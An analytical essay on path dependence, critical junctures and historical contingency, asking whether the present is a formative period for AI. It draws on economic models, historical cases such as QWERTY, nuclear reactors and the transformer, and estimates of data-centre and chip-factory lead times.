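In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how increasing returns can turn small accidents into lasting outcomes. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each adopts whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and then keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

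In Puffert's version of the numbers, people who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8 at first, while the others value B at 10 and A at 8. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its extra value outweighs the two-point preference for B, so even people who naturally prefer B choose A, and nobody adopts B again.

Until one technology leads by 21 adoptions, the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings from coin tosses. One side is certain to reach that lead eventually, after 441 adoptions on average. An observer who knows everyone's preferences and all the payoffs, but not the order in which adopters arrive, can predict that one technology will take the market but not which one.

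Arthur contrasts this with technologies that have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. When two such technologies compete, the one that gets ahead becomes less attractive, and some buyers switch to the other. In his model, the market ends up evenly split regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

In the model, a small subsidy can also change which technology wins, but only before the market locks in to one of them. Suppose someone pays a buyer who prefers B to take A instead. With these numbers, that raises A's chance of winning by 2/42, or about five percentage points, whether the buyer is the third or the three-hundredth, as long as neither technology has won. After lock-in, a small subsidy achieves nothing, because the gap in value widens with every sale. The very first sales are therefore not special in this model,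 and nobody can tell in advance when the market will lock in.

Arthur used different payoffs to show that the worse technology can win. Everyone now has the same tastes, but B improves faster:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The first buyer takes A, because A is worth 10 and B is worth only 4. This purchase makes A worth slightly more, so the next buyer takes it too, and no one ever buys B. If everyone had taken B, all the buyers after about the thirtieth would have been better off.

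The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1995 that somebody would notice B's potential. A company that owned B could make up the difference for the first 20 buyers, at a total cost of 63 units. B would then be worth more than A without any subsidy. If the company charged each later buyer the full difference, it would recover its money by the forty-first buyer. Arthur's result therefore requires either that nobody owns B or that people can't foresee how good it will become. Puffert thinks poor foresight is normal for new products in untested markets, and this seems right, but the reply still rules out many cases. Arthur also points out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that foresight can strengthen the tendency to lock in, when buyers have rational expectations about what later buyers will choose.

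### How much the first steps settle

The *Pólya urn* is a simple case where we can calculate how much early events matter. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so every red draw makes red more likely next time. Neither colour ever drives out the other, but the proportion of red balls gradually settles at a value that, at the start, was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

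On average, the next draw leaves the proportion unchanged, so the present proportion is always the best estimate of the final one. The share of variance settled so far is therefore the variance of the present proportion, calculated before any draws, divided by the final proportion's variance, 1/12. After one draw the proportion is either 1/3 or 2/3, which gives a variance of (1/6)², or 1/36, so the first draw settles a third of the variance.

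After n draws there are n + 2 balls, and the number of red ones is equally likely to be anything from 1 to n + 1. The variance of the proportion is then n/(12(n + 2)), and dividing by 1/12 gives

share settled by the first n draws = n/(n + 2)

The first 10 draws settle 10/12, or 83%. The first 20 settle 91%, so draws 11 to 20 add only about 8 percentage points, and draws 91 to 100 add 0.2 points.

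Every draw follows the same rules, and the early ones matter more only because the urn holds few balls when they happen. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, the formula becomes n/(n + 100), and the first ten draws settle just 9%. Whether the present is a formative time for AI therefore depends partly on how many earlier choices already weigh on the outcome. There may be few for laws written specifically about AI, but there are a great many for electricity grids.

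The draws determine the outcome without anyone steering it. Adding an extra red ball before the first draw would raise the expected final proportion of red from 50% to 67%, but adding it when there were already 50 of each colour would raise it to only 50.5%.

Many other processes return to an average after a shock. Suppose a disturbance loses a tenth of its remaining effect every year. A shock of 10 units shrinks to 3.5 after ten years and 0.05 after fifty. If new shocks of similar size arrive every year, the last decade before year 100 accounts for 88% of the variance in that year's level, while the first decade accounts for less than a hundred-millionth. For year 200, the 190s account for the same 88%, so no early period is decisive for a process like this.

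The effects of bombing on cities seem to wash out, meaning that the cities end up much as they would have been anyway. Riley Harris's *Summary*, a short account of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *The scope of longtermism*, cites studies of cities in Japan and Vietnam that found no remaining effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century after the bombing. But this holds only for the outcomes the researchers measured. The war in Vietnam had a lasting effect on who holds power, since the side that won still governs the country.

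### The keyboard and the reactor

The best-known example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged its letters in 1873, partly to stop the typebars from jamming on an early typewriter design that soon went out of use. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned on those machines too. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, could not displace QWERTY, although experiments seemed to show that Dvorak was much better. Arthur's 1983 paper repeats a report that it was 35% faster.

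Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind claims of the Dvorak keyboard's superiority were dubious. They cited other studies that put its advantage over QWERTY at 2–6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. They also challenged the popular story that QWERTY owed its success to one typing contest, by showing that typists on other keyboards had won contests too. But they didn't address David's argument about typing schools. They suggested that makers of other typewriters could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so when it mattered.

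QWERTY is probably slightly worse than layouts people could use today, though by much less than David thought. It is less certain that it became standard by accident, because nobody has established how much early typing training came from schools and how much from manufacturers. It is also a weak example of a bad choice, because the Dvorak layout did not exist when QWERTY became standard.

To sort out such cases, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

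- **First degree:** history influenced the outcome, but the result is no less efficient than the alternatives.
- **Second degree:** the outcome is worse than some alternative, but people could not have foreseen this, or changing course would cost more than it gained.
- **Third degree:** people could have had something better at a worthwhile cost, and failed to get it.

They think that only third-degree cases would be market failures and that nobody has found one. QWERTY is second-degree at most, since retraining typists would probably cost more than it gained. The coal wagons come closer to the third degree, although that depends on whether changing the owners' legal rights earlier would have been worth the effort.

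Puffert points out that this scheme leaves out who wins and who loses. Two technical standards might serve the public equally well but make different companies rich. Someone who worries that the next few years will decide who holds power over AI is worried about who wins, so a finding that the result was efficient would not reassure them.

Nuclear power is a more consequential example. Most reactors are *light-water* reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. The economist Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the reversal to early adoption and learning. Engineers adapted the light-water design from submarines, and it was rushed into civilian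 use because, during the Cold War, a quick demonstration of peaceful nuclear power mattered more politically than finding the best reactor. The experience engineers gained with the design made it the sensible choice for later plants.

Cowan also argues that other designs might have turned out better with the same amount of development. This is hard to test because those designs never received that much development. Comparing today's reactors only shows how good each design is after very unequal investment. The case is much better evidence that an early choice lasted than that it was wrong.

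A period may have been decisive if its outcome was open and then lasted, even if the option that won was no worse than its rivals. Inferiority is useful mainly as evidence that things could have gone differently, because the merits of a clearly worse option can't explain why it survived. If the option is roughly as good as its rivals, a historian needs other evidence.

### Critical junctures

Governments deliberately pushed the Cold War rush for reactors, so it would be odd to call it a small accident. The political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), make a similar complaint about applying Arthur's model to politics. Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A dog running into the road could determine which side everyone ends up using. In much of Europe, however, politicians chose the side.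 Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it from Belgium to Poland.

Capoccia and Kelemen define a *critical juncture* as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. This definition roughly combines the settlement and leverage tests. The period must be short compared with how long its effects last, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome observed a century later, but not for one observed the following year. If 2025–2030 is a critical juncture for AI, its effects should last for several decades, so nobody will be able to confirm it for a long time. Capoccia and Kelemen add that the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely ordinary constraints are to return and narrow people's choices.

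People must also have had real alternatives. At a *tipping point*, a slowly growing pressure passes a threshold, and the change can look just as dramatic even when people had no alternatives. If cheaper chips would have made large AI models affordable at about the same time whatever anyone did, the models' sudden arrival was a tipping point. To tell the difference, a historian has to reconstruct who made which decision, what else they could have chosen, and what would probably have followed. The political scientist Hillel Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes the conditions that loosen constraints from those that then send countries in different directions. A crisis may weaken every government's opposition to new laws, but what each government then does depends on other conditions.

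A period can be a critical juncture for one institution but not for others around it. For example, a country's party system might be in flux while its form of government is stable.

A critical juncture can end without any change. Capoccia and Kelemen count an episode as a *near miss* if people seriously considered an alternative and could have adopted it, but rejected it. Capoccia's research on interwar Europe compares democracies that collapsed with others whose leaders narrowly prevented a collapse. Studying only the democracies that collapsed would make it hard to see which decisions saved the others.

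Omitting near misses also makes crises seem more likely to lead to reform than they are. Suppose reform was possible in twenty crises, and four led to lasting reform. Someone who looks back from the four reforms finds that a crisis preceded each one, although only a fifth of the crises led to reform. But counting something as a near miss requires evidence that reform was close, such as a draft law that nearly passed, because otherwise any uneventful year could count as one.

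### Thorstad's case that most effects don't matter for long

Thorstad argues against the view that the best action is usually the one with the best long-term consequences. His argument could also undermine most claims about decisive periods. As Harris explains it, the further ahead one looks, the less likely an action is to have its intended effect, but the more people that effect might reach. Suppose an effect has a 50% chance of surviving each century. If it is worth the same in every century, all later centuries together add only as much expected value as the first. The long run dominates only if the value at stake grows about as fast as the chance of survival shrinks.

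Thorstad thinks the probability usually falls faster, which he calls *rapid diminution*. Besides the bombed cities, he points out that few events have well-established effects over very long periods. One candidate is the African slave trade, which seems to have reduced trust and income in the places it affected. But some of these findings have other possible explanations, and the events tended to have enormous short-term effects too. The small accidents that interest economists do sometimes have lasting results, but those results can be unimportant. Stephenson's gauge has lasted for two centuries, and engineers don't think the benefits of replacing it would justify the cost.

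Thorstad's second objection would apply even if effects lasted. People have no record of successful forecasts over centuries, and their forecasts over 20 or 30 years are not very good. He concludes that the possible good and harm usually cancel out, because we can't tell which actions would help. (He calls this "washing out", though other writers use that phrase for effects that fade.) He also argues that evidence that an action will help should not persuade us much, because we see only a small part of the relevant evidence and the rest might point the other way. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since partial evidence is often better than none, but it is a serious concern for effects centuries away.

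Finally, people may not think of the best option even when it is open to them. Thorstad calls this *option unawareness*, and MacAskill's hunter-gatherer is in a similar position.

Thorstad accepts that there are exceptions, such as Spaceguard, a programme that searched for asteroids on course to hit Earth. Extinction is permanent, so the benefit of preventing it does not fade in the usual way. Astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and it is clear which outcome is better. People also knew that such a search was an option and could pay for it.

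A claim that some period is decisive for AI has to meet three conditions. There must be a mechanism that would keep the effect going, such as increasing returns or a group with the power to defend its position. There must be a reason to expect a particular action to do more good than harm, and people at the time must be able to recognise that action. Some writers expect AI to make the first condition much easier to meet, by helping whoever holds power to keep it indefinitely. Even if they are right, the other two would be no easier to meet, and the effects of a mistake would also last indefinitely.

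## Earlier periods judged with hindsight

History can show how often people recognise a decisive period while they are in it. For any past period, one can check whether people called it decisive at the time and whether it was formative, meaning that what happened in it still shaped the outcome decades later.

The most systematic evidence on this comes from American diplomacy. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, studied nearly two million US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. They scored how important each cable had seemed at the time from the labels its author gave it, such as a secret classification or a marking for the president's attention. Then they checked which cables historians had chosen, decades later, for the official record of American foreign policy. The results for 1979 were:

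| | Historians chose it | Historians left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed important at the time | 17 | 753 |
| Did not seem important | 151 | 320,733 |

Only about 2% of the cables that seemed important at the time became part of the record, and 90% of the cables in the record had not seemed important. The cables that historians later chose were still about 43 times as likely as others to have seemed important, a Bayes factor of 43. The 2% is low because historians chose only about 1 in 1,900 cables.

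The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even an observer who knew everything about the present could not judge its historical significance, because that depends on later events. To imitate such an observer, Risi and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the text and labels of the earlier cables. The model picked out 200 cables from 1979. Historians had chosen 27 of these, along with 141 that the model missed. One cable it ranked near the bottom, about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people, looks important now because of how gay rights later developed.

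These figures probably make prediction look worse than it is. Historians had no need to include every cable about the same negotiations, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms concerned the same subjects as its successes. There are also far fewer decades than cables, so the prior for a decade is higher. Nobody has compiled a similar record for whole periods, which leaves individual cases:

| | Proved formative | Did not prove formative |
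|---|---|---|
| Announced as decisive | Qin's chance to unify China; the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons, 1946 (in part) | Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982; the open letter on pausing AI, 2023 (so far) |
| Not announced | Programmable graphics chips, 2006; an image-recognition result, 2012; the transformer, a design for neural networks, 2017 | Chips for neural networks, around 1990 |

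### Li Si and the Baruch Plan

Li Si told the ruler of Qin that he could remove the other Chinese states as easily as dust from a kitchen stove, but that if he waited, they would recover and form an alliance against him. MacAskill treats this advice as a case of bias, but it was a rather good forecast. Qin did unify China. Its dynasty soon fell, but the Han reunited most of the country within a few years and kept much of Qin's system of government.

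The chance might not have passed as quickly as Li Si claimed. Qin had been the strongest state for decades, and several alliances against it had already broken up. A ruler who waited ten years might well have won anyway. The Han later reunited the country quickly, which also suggests that unification did not depend on one decision. Li Si had a motive to exaggerate, since he was a foreigner seeking advancement at the Qin court. His example shows that the tone of an announcement is poor evidence of how urgent a moment is, because bias or ambition can lead someone to overstate the urgency even when the moment matters.

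In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear weapons to a United Nations commission, and told its members that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

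The world rejected Baruch's plan and has still avoided nuclear war for eighty years, so his warning has not literally come true. He was closer to the truth about who would own the bombs, since states took control of them in those years and have kept it. Countries had later chances to agree on inspections, notably through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but they never again came as close to international ownership.

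Even in 1946, an agreement may not have been very close. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and had spies inside the American project, so he had little reason to accept foreign inspectors and a lasting American lead in know-how. An offer that kept the veto might have prolonged the talks, but it probably would not have produced an agreement. The early years of the nuclear age therefore pass the settlement test, but it is doubtful that the negotiators had much leverage.

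### The Fifth Generation and the 2023 letter

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which were meant to do many calculations in parallel, reason by logical rules and talk with users in ordinary language. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan might take the lead in computing, and the United States and Britain started large programmes of their own.

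The project produced working parallel machines, but ordinary processors were improving so fast that few customers had reason to buy them, and the expected commercial breakthrough never came. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) lists the project among several that favoured logic programming and were poorly suited to neural networks. The planners correctly expected AI to need massively parallel hardware, but they expected that hardware to run logic programs rather than neural networks. They failed the direction test, so a larger budget might only have produced more of the wrong machines. Without the project, AI in the 2010s would probably have looked much the same, though foreign governments might have spent less on the field in the 1980s.

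The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The institute asked all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

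No leading developer announced a pause in response. A six-month pause might not have changed much by itself, since OpenAI was not yet training GPT-4's successor that April, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The rules that developers were supposed to write during the pause could have mattered more, but nothing suggests that competing companies would have agreed on them within six months. The letter probably helped to put AI risk on governments' agendas, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November. But ChatGPT had already made AI front-page news, so a similar meeting would probably have happened anyway.

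It is too early to say whether 2023 was a formative year for AI. The letter is easier to judge, because the pause it called for didn't happen. As with the critical junctures in the previous section, the episode counts as a near miss only if developers or governments seriously considered pausing.

### Graphics chips, photographs and translation

Around 1990, engineers built several chips and machines specifically for neural networks. Few people outside the field noticed, and Hooker describes even the promising ones as short-lived, because custom chips were expensive and had no consumer market. Engineers therefore had the idea of special hardware for neural networks about two decades before it succeeded.

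The video game market eventually funded the hardware used to train neural networks. A graphics chip draws a picture by doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which can be split up in the same way. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let people write programs of any kind for its graphics chips in a version of the programming language C. Nvidia promoted it for science and engineering and did not suggest that it would decide the course of AI.

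Graphics chips greatly reduced the hardware needed to train neural networks. In Hooker's example, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 for a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Researchers would probably have moved to graphics chips within a few years even if Nvidia had not released CUDA. Some had already trained networks on them in 2004 by expressing the calculations as graphics operations, and Nvidia's main rival was opening its own chips to non-graphics work. Nvidia's position seems less inevitable than that move. Programs written for CUDA run on Nvidia's chips but not on its rivals', so each researcher who adopted it gave others another reason to use it.

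The 2012 result came from ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that they had trained on two gaming cards with CUDA. Each program could offer five labels per photograph. AlexNet's five were all wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, and the runner-up's for 26.2%. In their paper, the team claimed record results and predicted better ones with faster chips and more data. Within about two years, nearly all the leading entries were deep neural networks, which have many layers.

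Without AlexNet, deep learning would probably have caught on only slightly later. A Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 using deep networks on graphics chips. A suitable contest may have been less certain to appear than a network that could win it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that a method can come to be seen as superior because of the tests researchers happen to use, and then actually improve because its reputation attracts more work. ImageNet had over a million labelled photographs, enough to show what a large network could do. On a much smaller set, AlexNet might have won narrowly or not at all.

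Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer uses *attention*, which lets each word draw information from the others. In training it processes all the words at once, which suits graphics chips well. The team reported better translations after less training and hoped to extend the method to images and sound. OpenAI and Google built language models on the transformer the following year, and nearly all of today's frontier language models descend from it.

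Attention dated from 2014, and Facebook researchers had published a different translation network that also trained in parallel a month before the transformer paper. Even without the transformer, someone would probably have built large language models by the early 2020s, perhaps with another design and a few years late. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) warns against treating AI's present form as inevitable and asks where small changes would have had large effects. In these three cases, small changes seem more likely to have affected the dates, the designs and the winning companies than to have prevented deep learning from succeeding.

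### Whether someone else would have got there

That judgement depends on how easily other people could have replaced the ones who made the breakthroughs. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently, mostly at around the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for instance, filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, though nobody can know them in advance. If so, someone else would have made most great inventions, as with calculus, and individual inventors have very little leverage.

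The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, broadly agreed but argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" only when enough scientists are working on the problem, and that nobody knows how many are enough. Lists of multiple discoveries leave out the people who tried and failed. If a funding agency cut what looked like wasteful duplication, a discovery that had seemed inevitable might not happen for a long time. Merton also thought that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, so that without her the same discoveries would still come, but from several people.

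Researchers can also make a discovery that others ignore, as happened with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight in a neural network. By Hooker's dates, researchers invented it in 1963, 1976 and 1988. The repeated invention is strong evidence that someone would have found it, but deep networks did not become widely accepted until decades after 1963.

Lists of examples can't show how common multiple discovery is, since nobody lists all the discoveries made only once. INSEAD Knowledge describes a more systematic method of looking for pairs of papers that later scientists habitually cite together for the same finding. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews attempts to measure the rate and finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and less common for other ideas.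 (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports his estimates that perhaps 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has about an 8% chance of being reinvented within ten years, though the evidence on inventions is inconsistent.

The second figure understates how soon someone else would have made an invention that its inventor had missed, because it measures reinvention, and people rarely spend years looking for something they can read about in a journal. Taken literally, an 8% chance in each decade would mean waiting about 83 years for an even chance of getting the invention, which would make inventors almost irreplaceable. Image recognition and translation were also obvious goals that many well-funded teams were pursuing, and independent discovery is common under those conditions. For AlexNet or the transformer, a delay of a few years is a more plausible guess than decades.

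### The hardware lottery

The main argument on the other side is Hooker's *hardware lottery*. A research idea wins this lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost for decades. Training deep networks on ordinary processors used up the limited bandwidth between processor and memory. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers also used LISP or Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. On this account, rule-based AI dominated for so long partly because the available tools suited it.

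This doesn't necessarily contradict Ogburn and Thomas. Backpropagation may have been bound to appear, even though its success depended on machines that other people built for other purposes. How much contingency this adds depends on whether those machines could easily have been different. Hooker calls the use of graphics chips a "hardware fluke", and it was one for AI researchers, who had done nothing to bring it about. But millions of people wanted better-looking games, and the computer industry would have had to be very different for nobody to sell them parallel chips.

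The hardware lottery is better evidence about timing than about which ideas win in the end. Neural networks are the clearest example of a good idea that lost, and people know they were good because they later succeeded. If other ideas lost and never recovered, nobody can tell how good they were. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her closest test case is the capsule network, a design meant to fix some weaknesses of image-recognition networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that AI researchers now use. This shows that hardware was an obstacle, but capsule networks might also have failed on their merits.

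More specialised chips could make this kind of obstacle last longer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware tuned to transformers may lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it one piece at a time. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to the hardware lottery that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for chips not yet widely available and giving manufacturers a reason to make them. This reply is fair for researchers whose ideas need only modest changes, but it helps less with a radical idea. By Hooker's figures, a new generation of chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and pays off only if its use lasts more than three years.

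### How selection and hindsight distort the cases

A few cases like these can disprove a general rule. Li Si's advice shows that people who call their own time decisive are sometimes right, and the transformer shows that a formative event may happen without anyone making such a claim. The cases can't show how often either happens, because anyone who picks two examples for each of the four combinations will find that half of the claims were correct, whatever the true proportion. Of the 1979 cables, 99.7% were "not important then, not important later", yet this combination is the hardest to illustrate because historians have little reason to write about it.

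The surviving record is selective too. Li Si's words come from a history written more than a century later, under an empire that owed its form to the Qin conquest. If the conquest had failed, few people would quote him now. Anyone who looks hard enough can also find someone announcing a decisive moment in almost any year. Risi and colleagues found that the phrase "historic moment" was used more than a hundred times a month.

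How important a period seems also depends on when it is judged. A historian writing in 2005 could reasonably have considered the neural-network research of the 1980s overrated, but by 2015 she would have had to revise that judgment. Judgments about 2023 could change in the same way.

*Hindsight bias* is people's tendency to believe, once they know what happened, that they would have predicted it. It affects estimates of what would have happened otherwise. Someone who knows that deep learning succeeded can easily trace the steps that led there and conclude that without AlexNet it would have succeeded a year or two later, even though most computer-vision researchers in 2011 would not have predicted that success.

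*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. Before an archive opens, historians should write down what they expect it to contain and how confident they are, then later compare this with the documents. For example, at least one historian had concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively stopped being an issue in 1940, but newly found records show they caused diplomatic tension for decades after. The method works only if the evidence eventually appears, and it tests claims about what people did, not about what would have happened if they had acted differently.

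New evidence could still settle part of the argument about the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Much of what AI companies said internally that spring is still private, and lawsuits or leaks may reveal more of it. A historian could estimate now how likely it is that any leading developer came close to pausing. If internal messages showed that one did, the letter would count as having nearly succeeded, and the companies would have had more choice in 2023 than their public statements suggested.

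## Data centres, chips and power: lead times and lasting assets

A decision about AI hardware takes effect only when somebody has finished building the hardware. The wait between deciding on a project and having it in use is its *lead time*, so

last date to decide = date of use − lead time

If lead times are long, people settle how much compute there will be in 2030 well before 2030.

### Working backwards from 2030

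In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Second and Ho (2025) estimated how long an AI developer has to wait for compute at different levels of spending. The table gives their estimates, and the last column shows when a developer would therefore have to decide in order to have the compute by the end of 2030.

| What the developer waits for | Its investment in compute | Lead time | Last date to decide |
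|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 | end of 2030 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months | mid-2030 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | end of 2028 to end of 2029 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | end of 2027 to end of 2028 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | end of 2028 |
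| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | end of 2025 to end of 2026 |

Factories appear in the table because an investment of $300 billion might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, produced only one to two million H100s in 2024. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing power.)

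The deadline for a new chip factory is a few months earlier than the table suggests, because companies can install chips only after the factory has made them, and installation takes additional time. A company can build a data centre and a power plant at the same time, so it waits only for the slower of the two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes three to six months between the sale of a chip and its use, which puts the factory deadline between mid-2025 and autumn 2026. If these estimates are right, companies have already made most of the decisions about new factories that will affect 2030, though they can still upgrade old ones until about 2028.

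Much of the uncertainty about lead times for chip factories concerns permits. According to Epoch AI, American chip factories took about 2.5 years to build between 2010 and 2020, while federal environmental reviews took around 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018. Second and Ho expect the current US government to be less of an obstacle. Officials can lengthen or shorten the permitting process, which gives them some influence over the supply of chips several years later.

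Later measurements for data centres roughly agree with the table. GlobeSt (2026), describing Epoch AI's database of large sites, reports that they take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. The full lead time from a company's decision to build is longer, because Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible in satellite images or permits. By then the company has already found the land and probably much of the money.

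### One more year for each tenfold increase

Second and Ho summarise their estimates with the rule that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Later in the same article, they say the increase might be only four months "instead of 8 months", which suggests that their best guess was eight months rather than a year. They don't explain the difference.

They apply the rule to OpenAI, which they think had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect it around 2035.

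Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold steps, so a one-year delay per step would account for less than two of those five years. The rest depends on the delays accumulating. Second and Ho argue that the returns on a thousandfold increase are too uncertain for anyone to pay for it all at once. Investors will instead pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide about the next. A longer lead time therefore delays both the compute and the evidence of whether it was worth buying.

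The argument is weakest in assuming that investors will wait for each data centre to open before committing to more, as its proponents partly acknowledge. Investors might learn enough sooner from better tests of AI's economic value, or they might commit without waiting for evidence. Meta's commitments to future data centre leases rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*.

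### What stays in use

How long something takes to build is a separate question from how long it lasts. Second and Ho's estimates concern the first, and Epoch AI has to make assumptions about the second in its model of a one-gigawatt American data centre. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The model turns the price of each asset into a yearly cost with a *capital recovery factor*, the fraction of the price that the owner has to earn back each year to recover it, with a return, before the asset wears out. For a lifetime of n years and a required return of r,

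factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The model uses factors of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building. At an illustrative required return of 9%, these correspond to lifetimes of about five and a half years for the servers and nearly fourteen for the building. The building would therefore house two or three generations of chips over its life. The model treats land separately because land doesn't depreciate in this way.

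The lifetime of the chips is the least certain of these figures and the most expensive to get wrong. Epoch AI calculates that the data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if its IT equipment lasted three years, but $7 billion if it lasted seven. Most of the initial spending is on this short-lived equipment. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for IT hardware.

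Power plants commonly run for several decades. Epoch AI cites Three Mile Island, where one of the reactors first ran in 1974, as an example of old capacity reopening for AI. A chip factory can also last for decades, but it stays at the leading edge for only a few years unless its owner installs new equipment. Most of that equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it.

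Grid connections can outlast the business that first needed them. OpenAI's planned data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, is on the site of a Foxconn factory. The site already has a substation, so Epoch AI expects the data centre to draw its power from the grid. Google once converted an old mill into a data centre. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* attributes the mill's value more to its power connection, pumps and water access than to the building.

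The choice of chip matters for perhaps six years, while the choice of site or energy source could matter for thirty. Stephenson's railway gauge similarly outlasted his rails and wagons. A company that builds a gas plant for a data centre in 2027 may have replaced the chips five times before the plant closes. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental harm, and long-lived power plants are an obvious example.

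Ownership can last as long as the site, but the owner of a machine is not always its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of the largest systems, notes that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because companies rent out so much computing power over the internet.

### The hardware of 2026 as a share of 2030

The main argument against treating these years as decisive for infrastructure is that companies will later build far more than they have now. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year, its compute today is 1/gᵗ of its compute in t years. At Second and Ho's rate of 2.2, its compute at the end of 2026 is 1/2.2⁴, or about 4%, of its compute at the end of 2030. At a rate of 1.5, the figure is about 20%. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and if it kept tripling each year, the figure would be just over 1%.

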